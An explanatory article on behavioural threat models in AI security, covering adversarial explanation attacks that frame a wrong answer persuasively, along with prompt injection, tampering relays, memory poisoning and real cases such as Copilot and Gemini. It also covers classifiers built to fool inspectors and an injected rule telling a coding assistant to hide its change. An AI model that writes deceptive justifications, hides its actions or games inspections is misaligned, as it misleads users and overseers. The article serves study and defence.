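# Behavioural threat models in AI security: attacks on the explanation and its reader, not on the model

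## What is a behavioural threat model?

In AI security, a behavioural threat model describes an attacker who targets what a person does with an AI system's output, rather than how the system computes it. Suppose a financial adviser gives an investment assistant a client's financial profile and the market outlook, and asks which of several options suits the client best. The assistant recommends option A, but this client cannot afford the risk, and the right choice was option B, a conservative bond fund. If the screen had shown only that the model predicts A, the adviser might have been uneasy enough to check. Instead, it shows a sentence citing a paper in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, according to which portfolios of a certain type earn higher returns for the risk they carry. The adviser finds this convincing and puts the client's money into A.

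Now suppose an attacker arranged for that sentence to appear. The attacker changed only the justification, not the client's file or the recommendation, which was still A. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) named this kind of threat in *When AI Persuades*. The investment question and both styles of justification come from that paper, which does not say whether A suits the client.

### What a threat model states

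A threat model is a set of assumptions about an attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), a guide to testing the defences of machine-learning systems, divides these assumptions into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) uses the same headings in its taxonomy of attacks on AI.

The attacker's goal must be defined precisely enough to tell success from failure. Someone who attacks a malware detector wants it to pass a malicious program as harmless. Getting it to flag a harmless program as malicious may be of no use to the attacker, in which case it doesn't count as a success. The attacker's knowledge can range from a full view of the system's inner workings to only the answers that any customer can get from it. Capabilities are the things the attacker can change, and a threat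 model must limit them. An attacker with no limits could flip bits in the model's parameters or corrupt the data on its way in, which would defeat any defence designed for a narrower problem. Carlini and colleagues add a more scientific reason, which is that the claim that a system is safe is either impossible or trivially easy to refute if nobody has stated what the attacker may do.

In research on adversarial examples (inputs with small changes that make a model answer wrongly), there is usually a numerical limit on how much the attacker may change the input. For example, the attacker may change an image, but no pixel by more than a small amount ε.

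### Integrity, of data and of communication

NIST defines information security by three aims: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Its glossary, using the wording of a US statute, defines integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". This includes authenticity (the message comes from its stated source) and non-repudiation (the sender cannot later deny having sent it). If someone changes the amount on a bank transfer in transit, the transfer has lost its integrity, even if the details stayed secret and the money arrived on time.

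"Integrity" has a wider meaning for AI systems. In NIST's 2025 taxonomy, an attacker violates the integrity of a generative system by making it perform badly at its intended task and produce output that serves the attacker. NIST adds that such violations can turn users' trust against them.

Fan and colleagues say their attacker compromises *communication integrity* "by manipulating how explanations are framed". They do not define the term separately, but their usage makes it clear enough that a system has communication integrity if no attacker has tried to mislead its user by shaping what it tells them.

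The older notion covers part of this. If software between the model and the screen rewrites the explanation, that is improper modification in the ordinary sense, and a cryptographic check that compares the text sent with the text received would expose it. The same check would find nothing if the attacker had changed the model's standing instructions for writing explanations, because the text would arrive exactly as the model produced it. The sentences might even be true. The one about portfolio returns may well be, but it has no bearing on whether this particular client should buy A. Communication integrity therefore depends on a message's purpose as well as its wording, which makes it much harder to verify than the integrity of a file.

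A behavioural threat model must also include an attacker. A model that invents a citation on its own misleads its user just as badly, but that is a reliability problem. Fan and colleagues make the same distinction, separating their subject from earlier work that traced misplaced trust to model errors or unintentional design flaws.

### The pipeline and the attacker's place in it

Fan and colleagues describe AI-assisted decision making as a chain:

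$$x \to \text{AI model} \to (\hat{y}, e) \to H \to y_h$$

The input *x* is the task, which in the investment case consists of the client's profile, the market outlook and the question. The model takes *x* and produces an answer *ŷ* (the hat marks a prediction), here "option A", and an explanation *e*, which a large language model writes in ordinary prose. A human, *H*, reads both and makes the final decision, *y<sub>h</sub>*. The correct answer is *y*, so *ŷ* ≠ *y* means the model is wrong.

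In the last part of the chain, the human decision loop, *H* reads the answer and the explanation, judges them, and accepts or rejects the answer. Conventional attacks start earlier in the chain. Adversarial examples alter *x*, and data poisoning plants bad material in the model's training data. A behavioural attacker targets the explanation, *e*.

Like an ordinary threat model, a behavioural threat model specifies the attacker's goal, access and limits. The attacker wants *H* to accept *ŷ* when *ŷ* is wrong, and can access the process that generates or delivers the explanation. In one of Fan and colleagues' scenarios, a financial assistant displays its explanations on a web page, where intermediate software can intercept and rewrite the text but cannot reach the logits, the raw scores from which the model derives its output. The attacker controls neither the task *x* nor the answer *ŷ*, and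 cannot alter the options on the user's screen. The explanation must also remain well-formed and suit its context, which rules out gibberish and open threats.

The attacker controls the *framing*, which is the reasoning pattern, evidence, tone and layout the system uses to justify an answer. In what Fan and colleagues call an *adversarial explanation attack*, the attacker manipulates the framing so that users keep trusting an incorrect answer.

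With *x* and a wrong *ŷ* held fixed, an attack succeeds if the adviser accepts option A after reading the attacker's version of the explanation, *e′*, but would have rejected it after reading *e*. This test is strict because it requires knowing what the same person would have done with the other text. In their experiment, Fan and colleagues instead measure the *trust miscalibration gap*, which is mean trust under adversarial explanations minus mean trust under benign ones.

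The limits on this attacker are loose by the standard that Carlini and colleagues set. Unlike ε, "suits its context" is not a number, and reasonable people could disagree about whether an invented journal article meets it. This may be unavoidable, as there is no agreed measure of how far an explanation differs from an honest one. Carlini and colleagues do accept other kinds of limits where changes need not be small. Disguised malware, for example, only has to keep working as malware. Still, anyone who claims a defence against adversarial explanations will have to specify which explanations the attacker is allowed to write.

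Fan and colleagues say little about what the attacker knows. Their attacker wants to raise trust on the tasks where *ŷ* ≠ *y* but cannot control *ŷ*, and so must wait for the model to make a mistake. An attacker who cannot tell wrong answers from right ones can only make all of them more persuasive, and some of the extra trust will then go to answers that deserve it. The threat is probably most serious where the model errs often, or where the attacker knows the subject better than the user does.

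That second condition may not be rare. Fan and colleagues say the main targets are users who lack expertise in the field and depend on explanations to decide what to do, though they think people with partial expertise may be susceptible too. They apply the threat model to medical and financial advisers, educational assistants and "copilots" (assistants inside other software).

### Why the explanation can be attacked

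People consult an assistant when working out the answer themselves would be slow or beyond them, so they are badly placed to compare *ŷ* with *y*. They can judge the explanation, or feel that they can. Designers provide it to help users trust the system when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. The *explanation channel* is the text or display that carries this justification. A dishonest explanation can influence the decision in any way that an honest one can.

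A second weakness is that the explanation need not match the computation behind the answer. Researchers call an explanation *plausible* if it sounds right to the reader and *faithful* if it reports how the model actually reached its answer. A reader can judge plausibility at a glance but usually has no way to judge faithfulness.

In a sample question from Fan and colleagues' study, the AI's explanation sounds plausible but conflicts with the answer it is meant to support. The question is what keeps food out of the larynx during swallowing, and the AI's answer is "upward movement of the epiglottis". The explanation compares the epiglottis to a smart lid that temporarily covers the airway, and cites a well-known physiology textbook by its authors and ISBN. The study does not mark the answer as right or wrong. But a lid comes down onto the opening it covers, while the answer has the epiglottis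 moving up, and a reader can easily miss this mismatch.

*Feature attribution* shows the same difference. This kind of explanation scores how much each input feature, such as the client's age or income, contributed to a prediction. The methods LIME and SHAP calculate these scores by examining how a model's predictions depend on its inputs. A language model can also write that it based recommendation A on the client's age, income stability and long-term growth objectives, as in another of Fan and colleagues' investment examples. That sentence has the form of a feature attribution, but it can be written without calculating any scores, so an attacker can change the reasons just by writing different ones.

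The attacker's gain depends on whether the user acts on the answer. *Trust* is what users say about their willingness to depend on an answer, and *reliance* is whether they do depend on it. An adviser may rate an explanation highly but still phone a colleague before buying, or doubt it but click "accept" because it is late. In the pipeline, *y<sub>h</sub>* records reliance, while the trust miscalibration gap records trust.

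*Overreliance*, the behavioural attacker's goal, is accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong. The opposite error, rejecting a correct answer, is underreliance. An attacker could also aim for underreliance, for instance by giving a correct diagnosis a weak or confused justification so that the doctor dismisses it. This would also compromise communication integrity, but Fan and colleagues' definition covers only the acceptance of wrong answers.

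An attacker can reach the explanation channel through *prompt injection*, which means placing text where a language model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. NIST attributes the weakness to language models receiving instructions and data through the same channel, so that a sentence in a document can work as a command. In the direct form, the attacker is the person using the system. In the indirect form, a third party hides the instructions in a web page or file that the system will later consult, and the victim is often the user. Fan and colleagues' other scenario, a clinical decision support tool, is open to this kind of attack because a central configuration sets its prompt templates and explanation style. An injected instruction that reached those templates could change how the tool argues for each recommendation without changing the recommendation itself.

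## How does it differ from an attack on the model?

Attacks on a model either change what it computes, as adversarial examples and data poisoning do, or extract information from it. In *model inversion*, the attacker queries the model and uses the answers to reconstruct private details of its training data, such as a patient's record. Inversion doesn't need to alter anything, so it is better classed as "information extraction", a category Fan and colleagues use, than as an attack that alters predictions, which is how they list it elsewhere in the same paper.

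The table compares these attacks with the adversarial explanation attack. A model's *weights* are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an answer.

| Attack | What the attacker controls | What stays fixed | Whom the attack deceives | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | The input, within a small limit | The weights and the correct answer | The model | Share of altered inputs that the model gets wrong |
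| Data poisoning | Part of the training data | The inputs that users later submit | The developer, who trains on bad data, and then the users | Errors of the trained model, overall or on chosen inputs |
| Model inversion | The queries | The weights and the predictions | Nobody, since the harm is a loss of confidentiality | Match between the reconstruction and the private data |
| Adversarial explanation attack | The framing of the explanation | The task, the answer and the options on screen | The user | Extra trust in wrong answers, or extra acceptance of them |

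Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, point out that the usual definition of an adversarial example treats people only as viewers of the input, who must not notice the change. But many users also see the output, and a radiologist who sees a healthy scan labelled "tumour" may overrule the model.

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, call an attack that fools the model "only halfway successful", because the wrong prediction still has to get past the user. They searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 and found only nine that dealt seriously with human factors. Their keyword and similarity filters may have missed some, but even several times nine would be very few. The behavioural attacker starts with a model that is already wrong and tries to keep the user from noticing.

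### How much harm the attack can do

Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong. Its users accept all 90 correct answers and five of the wrong ones, and whenever they reject a wrong answer they find the right one. An attacker then rewrites the explanations, and users accept eight of the wrong answers instead of five. The error rate of their final decisions rises from 5% to 8%, but the model is still 90% accurate, so anyone who monitors only the model will see no change.

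If *m* is the model's error rate and *a* is the share of its wrong answers that users accept, the final error rate is

$$E = m \times a$$

Since *a* cannot exceed 1, *E* cannot exceed *m*. Even an attacker who persuades every user every time can only cancel out the users' own checking, which raises final errors to 10%, the same rate as if users accepted every answer unread. A more accurate model lowers this limit. If it errs on 2% of cases, the same rise in acceptance takes final errors from 1% to 1.6%, which is still 6,000 extra errors in a million decisions.

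Assuming that users always find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one may overstate the attack's harm. Suppose each question has four options, and a user who rejects the assistant's choice can only guess among the other three. When the assistant is wrong, two thirds of these guesses will also be wrong. Final errors are then 8.3% at 50% acceptance and 9.3% at 80%, so the attack adds one percentage point instead of three. The attack may therefore do less harm to the people who are easiest to persuade, because they would have got many of these questions wrong anyway. This doesn't apply if they would otherwise have asked an expert.

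An attacker can break through the ceiling by talking users out of correct answers. If users reject a share *r* of the correct answers, and each rejection leads to an error, the formula becomes

$$E = m\,a + (1-m)\,r$$

With *m* at 10%, *a* at 80% and *r* at 5%, final errors reach 12.5%. The attacker could also choose the answers. If the assistant gave wrong answers in 30 cases out of 100 and users accepted 80% of them, those alone would bring final errors to 24%. *Learning to Lie* studies an attacker who can do this. Three people and an AI assistant answer trivia questions as a team, and the people don't know that the assistant is adversarial. The assistant learns to predict how their trust changes and uses these predictions to steer the group's decisions. In the study, this harmed the team's performance.

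Fan and colleagues also had more control in their experiment than the attacker they describe. Their prompt told a language model which answer to justify, and that answer was wrong in 30 of the 40 tasks each participant saw. An attacker who has to wait for mistakes would match that rate only if the model were wrong three times out of four. This design is a reasonable way to collect many reactions to wrong answers, but it gives no estimate of how many final errors a real attack would add.

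### Changing the explanation through the input

Some attacks don't fit neatly into one row of the table. For example, an attacker can alter an input so that the explanation changes but the prediction does not. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) did this to image classifiers in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*. The explanations were maps that score each pixel by its relevance to the prediction, a kind of feature attribution.

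The attacker starts with a picture of a dog, say, and picks a target map, such as the one that belongs to a picture of a cat. A program then searches for a slightly altered dog picture that makes this quantity as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h(x_{adv}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{adv}) - g(x)\|^2$$

Here *x* is the original picture and *x<sub>adv</sub>* is the altered one. *g* is the network's output, *h* is its explanation map, and *h<sup>t</sup>* is the target map. The term with *h* is small when the altered picture's map resembles the target, and the term with *g* is small when the output has barely changed. γ sets the balance between the two terms. The program adjusts the pixels over a few thousand steps, and the altered picture ends up looking almost the same as the original.

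Dombrowski and colleagues tried this on 100 images for each of six explanation methods. The maps came to resemble their targets closely, and the classification stayed the same every time. In one demonstration, the target was an image of the words "this explanation was manipulated".

To see why this is possible, think of a contour line on a hiking map, where every point has the same height. The inputs that give a network the same output form a similar surface, with many more dimensions. An explanation based on gradients depends on which direction is steepest at a given point. Where the contour bends sharply, a short walk along it keeps you at the same height but swings the steepest direction round. For gradient maps, in a version of the network with its kinks smoothed out, Dombrowski and colleagues proved that

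$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{max}|\; d_g(p, p_0)$$

The left side is the change in the map between two points on the surface. It is at most the largest curvature, λ<sub>max</sub>, times the distance travelled along the surface, *d<sub>g</sub>*. A sharply curved surface can therefore allow large manipulations of the map.

This attack leaves the weights and the answer unchanged, as a behavioural attacker might. But it requires control of the input, which Fan and colleagues' attacker doesn't have. This version also uses the network's gradients. Dombrowski and colleagues measured how closely the maps matched, but did not test whether seeing one would make a doctor trust a diagnosis more.

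### Models built to pass an inspection

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) considers an attacker who owns the model. A company wants to deploy a classifier that discriminates by race, for instance in bail decisions. Regulators can submit cases and see the outputs, and they use LIME and SHAP to find which features matter. If they discover the bias, they will probably refuse approval.

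LIME and SHAP both take a real case, generate many altered copies of it, and fit a simple model to the classifier's answers on those copies. The copies often look unlike any real case. Changing features independently can produce a 20-year-old with a 25-year criminal record, for example. The company can therefore train a detector to separate copies from real cases, and build a classifier that works like this:

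$$\text{classifier}(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real case} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The system applies the biased rule, *f*, to real people and the harmless rule, ψ, to the inspectors' test cases. A car that runs cleanly only when its software detects an emissions test works on the same principle.

One dataset held records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida. The biased rule looked only at whether a defendant was African American, and the harmless one used invented features unrelated to race. Slack and colleagues report that standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag race as important for any test case. *SHLIME* (2025) proposed a countermeasure.

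A theoretical result suggests that the problem goes beyond these two methods. Real data occupy only a thin surface within the space of all possible inputs. A model's answers to real cases fix its behaviour along that surface, but its slope in directions off the surface can be almost anything. Gradient-based explanations include those slopes, so according to *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020), someone who retrains a model can manipulate its explanations arbitrarily.

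Both attacks alter the model, so they are attacks on the model if we classify them by the attacker's means. If we classify by aim, Slack and colleagues' attack looks behavioural, because it succeeds when a regulator approves a system that deserves rejection. That single decision covers every future case. The ceiling from the arithmetic doesn't limit this harm, because the attacker chose the biased rule.

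### When the answer and the explanation both change

Vadillo and colleagues sort attacks by whether the attacker changes the answer, the explanation or both. They report no experiments, but the cases they discuss show how narrow the definition of an adversarial explanation attack is.

Suppose a bank's system correctly refuses a loan, but an attacker has changed the reason it gives. The applicant spends a year fixing the wrong problem, applies again and is refused again. The formula for final errors doesn't count this as an error, because the refusal was correct and the applicant accepted it. Fan and colleagues' definition also excludes this case, even though an attacker deliberately misled someone through the explanation channel.

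In another case, the attacker makes the model give a wrong answer together with an explanation that supports it. Vadillo and colleagues call this the most direct extension of adversarial examples to models that explain themselves. In an adversarial explanation attack, the user would also see a wrong answer with a good argument for it, but the attacker waits for the model to make an error instead of causing one.

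Changing both can also help hide an ordinary attack. An analyst may check an explanation map for signs of tampering with an image, because the map can reveal the false class the attacker was aiming for. *Overcoming Adversarial Attacks for Human-in-the-Loop Applications* (McCoppin, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) shows an image with a map that reveals the false class, and a version with a manipulated map that hides it. The short paper doesn't test how often analysts miss such attacks.

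Sometimes the attacker needs no persuasive explanation. In what Vadillo and colleagues call *human error confirmation*, a doctor has made a wrong diagnosis and the model has the right one. The attacker alters the input so that the model agrees with the doctor. This raises the model's error rate, *m*, on the cases where the user is almost certain to accept the error.

Vadillo and colleagues also expect the user's expertise to matter. Any of these attacks could work on someone with no expertise, while only ambiguous cases would fool an expert, such as a picture of two objects in which the map highlights the less important one. This follows partly from their definition of a highly expert user as someone who will notice a wrong answer or explanation. Real experts get tired and make mistakes, so they may be easier to fool than the definition implies.

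### Attacks on the model that aim at trust

An attacker may also want people to stop relying on a good model. *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust and Reliance* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 225 crowd workers, who sorted bird pictures into nine categories with help from a classifier that was 96% accurate. In the first 16 tasks, the researchers altered five of the pictures so that the classifier gave a wrong answer. Some participants saw these errors on random tasks, and others saw them on tasks where people tend to be sure of their own judgement. The next ten tasks had no attacks, and the model was right every time.

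Participants who had seen the model fail on the tasks people found easy followed it less often in the last ten tasks (p = 0.031, meaning that a difference at least this large would arise about 3% of the time if timing had no effect). They also reported less trust, though the evidence was weaker (p = 0.07). How often they switched from their own initial answer to the model's did not differ significantly. The effect was small, with timing accounting for about 2% of the variation in reliance. Every participant experienced attacks, so the study could not measure how much the attacks reduced reliance in total.

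The model was right on all of the last ten tasks, so every final answer that differed from the model's was wrong. In the formula, this attacker raises *r*, the share of correct answers that users reject, and the damage can continue after the attack ends. Lu and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that estimates a user's current trust and decides whether the next attack is worth the resources it would take. In simulations, it did better than simpler strategies when attacks took a moderate amount of resources, but they did not test it on people.

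This experiment did not involve explanations. Each attack was an ordinary adversarial example, and the researchers measured success by what people did afterwards. The attacks therefore combine the aim of a behavioural threat model with the method of an attack on the model, and do not fit a strict division between the two. It makes more sense to describe what the attacker alters separately from what the attacker wants to achieve.

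An attacker who wants users to accept wrong answers must keep their trust, which they lose in the model when they notice errors. Fan and colleagues (2025) simulated such attacks over ten tasks, with a model that errs 20% of the time and a person who errs 10% of the time. Two attacks did more damage than any other number of attacks. They worked best with one at the beginning and one at the end, and accurate answers in between to rebuild trust.

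The paper's simplified formulas imply that a badly timed attack can help the victim. Suppose a single attack, certain to succeed, hits the first of ten tasks, and the user never trusts the model again. The average error rate is (1 + 9 × 0.1) / 10, or 19%. With no attack, a user who trusted the model throughout would err on 20% of tasks. If the same attack hits the last task instead, the average error rate is (1 + 9 × 0.2) / 10, or 28%. These numbers illustrate the mechanism but don't predict what people would do. The paper assumes that trust never returns after a single early attack, but does return when a second attack comes later.

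An adversarial explanation attack avoids part of this trade-off. It adds no wrong answers, so users have no more errors to notice than before.

### What "without touching the model" can mean

A behavioural attacker can also change the model. Fan and colleagues write that the adversary "does not modify the model, task input, or displayed answer", but they also list malicious fine-tuning and data poisoning as routes the attacker can use. Fine-tuning is further training, so both of these change the model's weights.

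"Not on the model" could mean that the weights are unchanged, or that the answer is unchanged, whatever has happened inside the model. In the strictest sense, it means that all of the model's computation is unchanged and the attacker has rewritten only the displayed text.

| Attack | Weights unchanged? | Answer unchanged? | All computation unchanged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software rewrites the explanation on its way to the screen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
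| An injected instruction changes how the model writes explanations | Yes | Not guaranteed | No |
| Malicious fine-tuning or poisoning changes the style of explanations | No | Not guaranteed | No |
| An altered image changes the explanation map | Yes | Yes | No |
| A biased classifier behaves well on test cases | No | Yes, on real cases | No |
| Adversarial examples hit tasks where users feel sure | Yes | No | No |

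An attack on the explanation may also change the answer, because a language model may use the same weights to write both, often in one stream of text. If the explanation comes first, a change in it can lead to a different answer. Even if the answer comes first, an instruction about style may affect the answer. An attacker who wants to keep the answers unchanged would have to compare them with and without the attack on many questions.

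Fan and colleagues' formal definition holds the model's answer, *ŷ*, fixed but places no condition on the weights. Fine-tuning that changes only a model's explanations therefore fits the definition, even though they state that the adversary does not modify the model. The ceiling on final errors also depends on the answer staying fixed, so it rises if fine-tuning makes the model give more wrong answers.

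The distinction also affects what a defender should check. Comparing the weights with a trusted copy would expose fine-tuning done after the copy was made, but it would miss an injected instruction or a rewritten display. Testing the model's accuracy would miss all three attacks if the answers stayed the same.

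## How does an attacker gain control of the explanation, and has it happened?

To change an explanation, an attacker must alter the model's input text, its weights, or its output text. Fan and colleagues list ways to do all three, but they cite only research papers for them, not reports of incidents. The methods differ considerably in how much access they require and who could notice them.

### Editing the prompt template

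The explanations in Fan and colleagues' clinical tool depend on a central *prompt template*, the standard text that the software sends to the model with each case. Suppose a hospital's template includes an instruction to give the evidence for and against each recommendation. If an attacker removed the request for opposing evidence, that one edit would change the explanations that every doctor in the hospital reads.

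The attacker needs permission to edit the configuration. Some hospital or vendor employees will have it, and an attacker may also get it with a stolen password. Fan and colleagues suggest prompt injection as a method of attack, but an instruction hidden in one patient's file would normally affect only the explanations the model writes with that file in its input. It could alter the template only if the tool could edit its own settings.

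This route changes the language model's computation but not its weights. The edit may also change the recommendation if the same language model both makes and explains it, but it can't if a separate risk model makes the recommendation and the language model only writes it up.

The vendor or the hospital's IT staff could find the edit by comparing the live template with the approved one. A doctor sees only the finished explanation and has little to compare it with.

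Checking against the approved version doesn't help if the attacker's text is already in it. This happened with Amazon Q, a coding assistant. According to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, the attacker obtained an access token with overly broad permissions and used it to add an instruction to the product's source code. The instruction, which told the assistant to delete files and cloud resources, reached users in version 1.84.0. The attacker's aim was destruction rather than misleading users, but the same access would probably have let them change how the assistant justified its suggestions.

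### Planting text that the model will read

Indirect prompt injection needs the least access. Google warns in its Workspace help pages that an attacker may need only to share malicious content with a user who later refers to it in a prompt. That content might be a referral letter for the clinical tool, or a company report or web page for the financial assistant.

Here too, the attack changes the computation but not the weights. Keeping the answer unchanged is harder than with a template, because an outsider who plants a document usually can't see what the model writes after reading it. The attacker could test the document on their own account with the same product, but the victim's other files and settings may change the result.

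Users are unlikely to notice text that the attacker has hidden. An operator who logs everything the model reads could find it later, but would need a reason to look.

The effects can also last beyond the conversation. MITRE ATLAS describes a demonstration in which a researcher hid an instruction in a shared file, and ChatGPT saved a list of false facts to its memory, where they could influence any later conversation. The chat window showed that ChatGPT had saved something, so an attentive user could have caught the change at that moment.

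### Rewriting the text on its way to the screen

An attacker could rewrite the explanations from Fan and colleagues' financial assistant through the firm's own web server, a browser extension, or a chat window that the firm bought from another company. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026), a web security paper, describes a hypothetical retail site that loads a third-party chatbot as external code. Anyone who compromised the chatbot's supplier could reach the customers of every site that used it.

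A *relay*, also called a router, is in a similar position. This service passes requests from an application to models from various providers, often at a lower price. Encryption protects the connection on each side, but a relay that decrypts the text to forward it can also change it.

Only this route can satisfy all three readings of "without touching the model", by leaving the weights, the answer and all of the computation unchanged. However, the computation may stay unchanged for only one exchange. In a longer conversation, the application often sends earlier messages back to the model, and these would include the attacker's version of the explanation.

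Neither the provider nor the user can easily detect the change, because neither sees both what the model wrote and what appeared on the screen. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) points out that a rewritten response in the correct format passes checks for anomalies. It proposes that providers sign their responses so that any later change would show.

Some relays tamper with what passes through them. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) measured 428 routers in *Your Agent Is Mine*. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports that nine of them injected malicious *tool calls*, which are requests for the user's software to carry out an action, and two used adaptive methods to escape detection. These routers interfered with what an assistant did, not with how it justified an answer. *Rewriting the Response Path* describes the attack on LiteLLM, a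 relay program, as malicious code in the software package, not altered responses.

In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, and confirmed no injection in 3,332 responses. This result is less reassuring about explanations, because they screened answers to coding and setup requests for harmful packages, commands and destinations, and a misleading paragraph about an investment contains none of these. They also compared the relays' answers with those of the official services, but scored only correctness, so an attacker who rewrote only the explanations would not affect the score.

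The comparison flagged nine of the 20 relays in the first round, and seven of those were among the ten cheapest. A substitute model, changed instructions or stored answers could each have caused this, and a customer can't tell which.

For identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input *tokens* (the fragments of text that providers bill by) than the official service did. The relays may have added text to each request, or they may just count tokens differently. If they added text, even the smallest surplus could hold several pages of instructions. Those instructions might be harmless, but they would enter the model's input, so a relay that used them to change explanations would also alter the model's computation.

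### Altering the model's training

An attacker can also add bad examples to a developer's fine-tuning data, tamper with the fine-tuning itself, or publish an altered model for others to download. A hospital that built its clinical tool on such a model would get the attacker's style of explanation even if its template was clean and its connection was secure.

This route can satisfy only one of the three readings, the one in which the answer stays the same, and only if the attacker takes care to preserve the answers. The developer is best placed to detect the attack, but needs a trusted copy of the weights to compare against. If the model was already compromised when the developer downloaded it, there may be no such copy, and someone would have to test the explanations directly.

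Tampered models do circulate. MITRE ATLAS records that the security company ReversingLabs found two models containing malware on Hugging Face, a site where people share models. The malware ran when a user loaded the model, and the site's scanner missed it. This was an attack on the user's computer rather than on their judgement. A scanner that looks for dangerous code would not detect a model whose only fault was writing misleading explanations.

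### Cases from real products

No confirmed attack is known to have changed only the explanation of an answer. In the closest cases, attackers changed the answer or tried to, and some also changed the presentation to make the answer believable.

| Case | Demonstration or real abuse? | What the attacker changed or tried to change | Harm to users shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites | Real abuse | Recommendations and cited sources, through the assistant's memory | No |
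| Hidden text in an email that Gemini summarised | Demonstration | The summary, by adding a false warning | No |
| A payment redirected through Microsoft 365 Copilot | Demonstration | The bank details, with a file cited in support | No |
| A rules file for a coding assistant | Demonstration | The code, and what the assistant told the developer about it | No |

Some companies' websites have buttons that offer to summarise a web page. Clicking one opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in, which also asks the assistant to remember the company as, for example, a trusted source. Microsoft (2026) found 50 different requests of this kind in 60 days of email traffic. They came from 31 legitimate businesses, in industries that included health and finance. Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools for adding such buttons to a website.

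Some of these requests came close to an attack on explanations. One asked the assistant to remember a health service as a source to cite. If the assistant later gave the same advice but cited that service, only the evidence, which is part of the framing, would have changed. But a trusted source can also change the advice, and Microsoft counted attempts without comparing answers from before and after them. It says their effect varied between assistants and over time. Its examples of harm, such as a business owner who puts the company's reserves into cryptocurrency, are hypothetical.

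Microsoft advises users to look through their assistant's saved memories, and security teams to search email and chat logs for links that contain such requests. Both checks seem sensible. Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references, which is a much weaker check because the assistant would write the explanation using the same poisoned memory, and might well cite the company that planted it.

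The Gemini attack required only the ability to send someone an email. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes how a researcher put an instruction in the email in text that the recipient could not see. When the recipient asked for a summary, Gemini added a security warning that looked as if it came from Google and urged the reader to act. The rest of the summary could have been accurate. The attacker placed a false statement in a text that the reader had reason to trust, rather than defending a wrong answer.

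Mail software could stop this attack by removing invisible text, and Google could scan summaries for phone numbers and urgent warnings. Startup Daily reported that Google had seen no evidence of active attacks using the method. According to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025), Google responded that it had updated its models to identify such hidden instructions.

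Presentation mattered more in the Copilot case, in which an employee asks Copilot for a supplier's bank details and Copilot gives the attacker's instead, citing a legitimate-looking file. According to Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS*, the attacker does not need to break into anyone's account, only to get the right text into the material that Copilot searches. Zenity's account ends with the victim transferring money, but this was a test. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces MITRE's record, lists it as an exercise from August 2024, and Fortune (2024) reported it as a demonstration by the researcher Michael Bargury.

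The false reference works as an adversarial explanation is meant to, by supplying evidence that makes the user less likely to question a wrong answer. The case falls outside Fan and colleagues' definition only because the attacker also supplied the answer.

Researchers used invisible characters to hide an instruction in a file of project rules that the coding assistant reads when it starts. The assistant then added a malicious script to the web pages it generated. According to MITRE ATLAS, the instruction also told the assistant not to mention the change. A developer who relied on the assistant's account of its work would have had no reason to look for the script.

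These attackers had good reasons to target the answer itself. A thief needs the employee to pay into a particular account, and a company wants its own name in the recommendation. Neither would do well to wait for the model to make a useful mistake and then defend it. Anyone who can inject an instruction can usually try to change the answer too.

Attacking only the explanation probably makes most sense when the attacker can't change the answer, as in a clinical tool whose recommendations come from a separate model. It could also suit an attacker who gains whenever users follow the advice, right or wrong, such as a dishonest broker who earns a commission on every trade.

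This kind of attack would be hard to recognise afterwards. If the client in the investment example lost money on option A, an investigator would find that the model had recommended it and would probably blame the model. The investigator would discover the altered explanation only if someone had kept the original text or thought to examine the template, so a lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried this.

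## How is a convincing explanation for a wrong answer made?

Researchers have built misleading explanations by leaving out what readers would object to, by searching for the explanation most likely to sway a simulated user, by telling a language model to argue for a wrong answer, and by choosing a style of argument from a list. These methods differ considerably in how much the attacker must first learn about the user.

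### Leaving out what readers would object to

The omission method comes from Lakkaraju and Bastani's *How do I fool you?* (2019), a study of bail decisions in the United States. A judge has to decide whether a defendant can go home before trial, and a model that predicts who will flee or reoffend could help. The researchers tested whether law students would approve a model they would reject if they knew how it worked.

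They first asked 47 students which of 37 facts about a defendant such a model should use and which it should ignore. Race and gender topped the list to ignore, and previous jail terms and missed court dates topped the list to use. They then used records of about 32,000 defendants to build a model that relied on race and gender but not on jail terms or missed court dates. One of its rules for African American defendants classed any man who did not pay rent as risky.

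The explanations were sets of if-then rules that imitate the model. The usual measure of such an explanation is its *fidelity*, the share of cases in which the explanation *E* gives the same prediction as the model *B*:

$$\text{fidelity}(E) = P\big(E(x) = B(x)\big)$$

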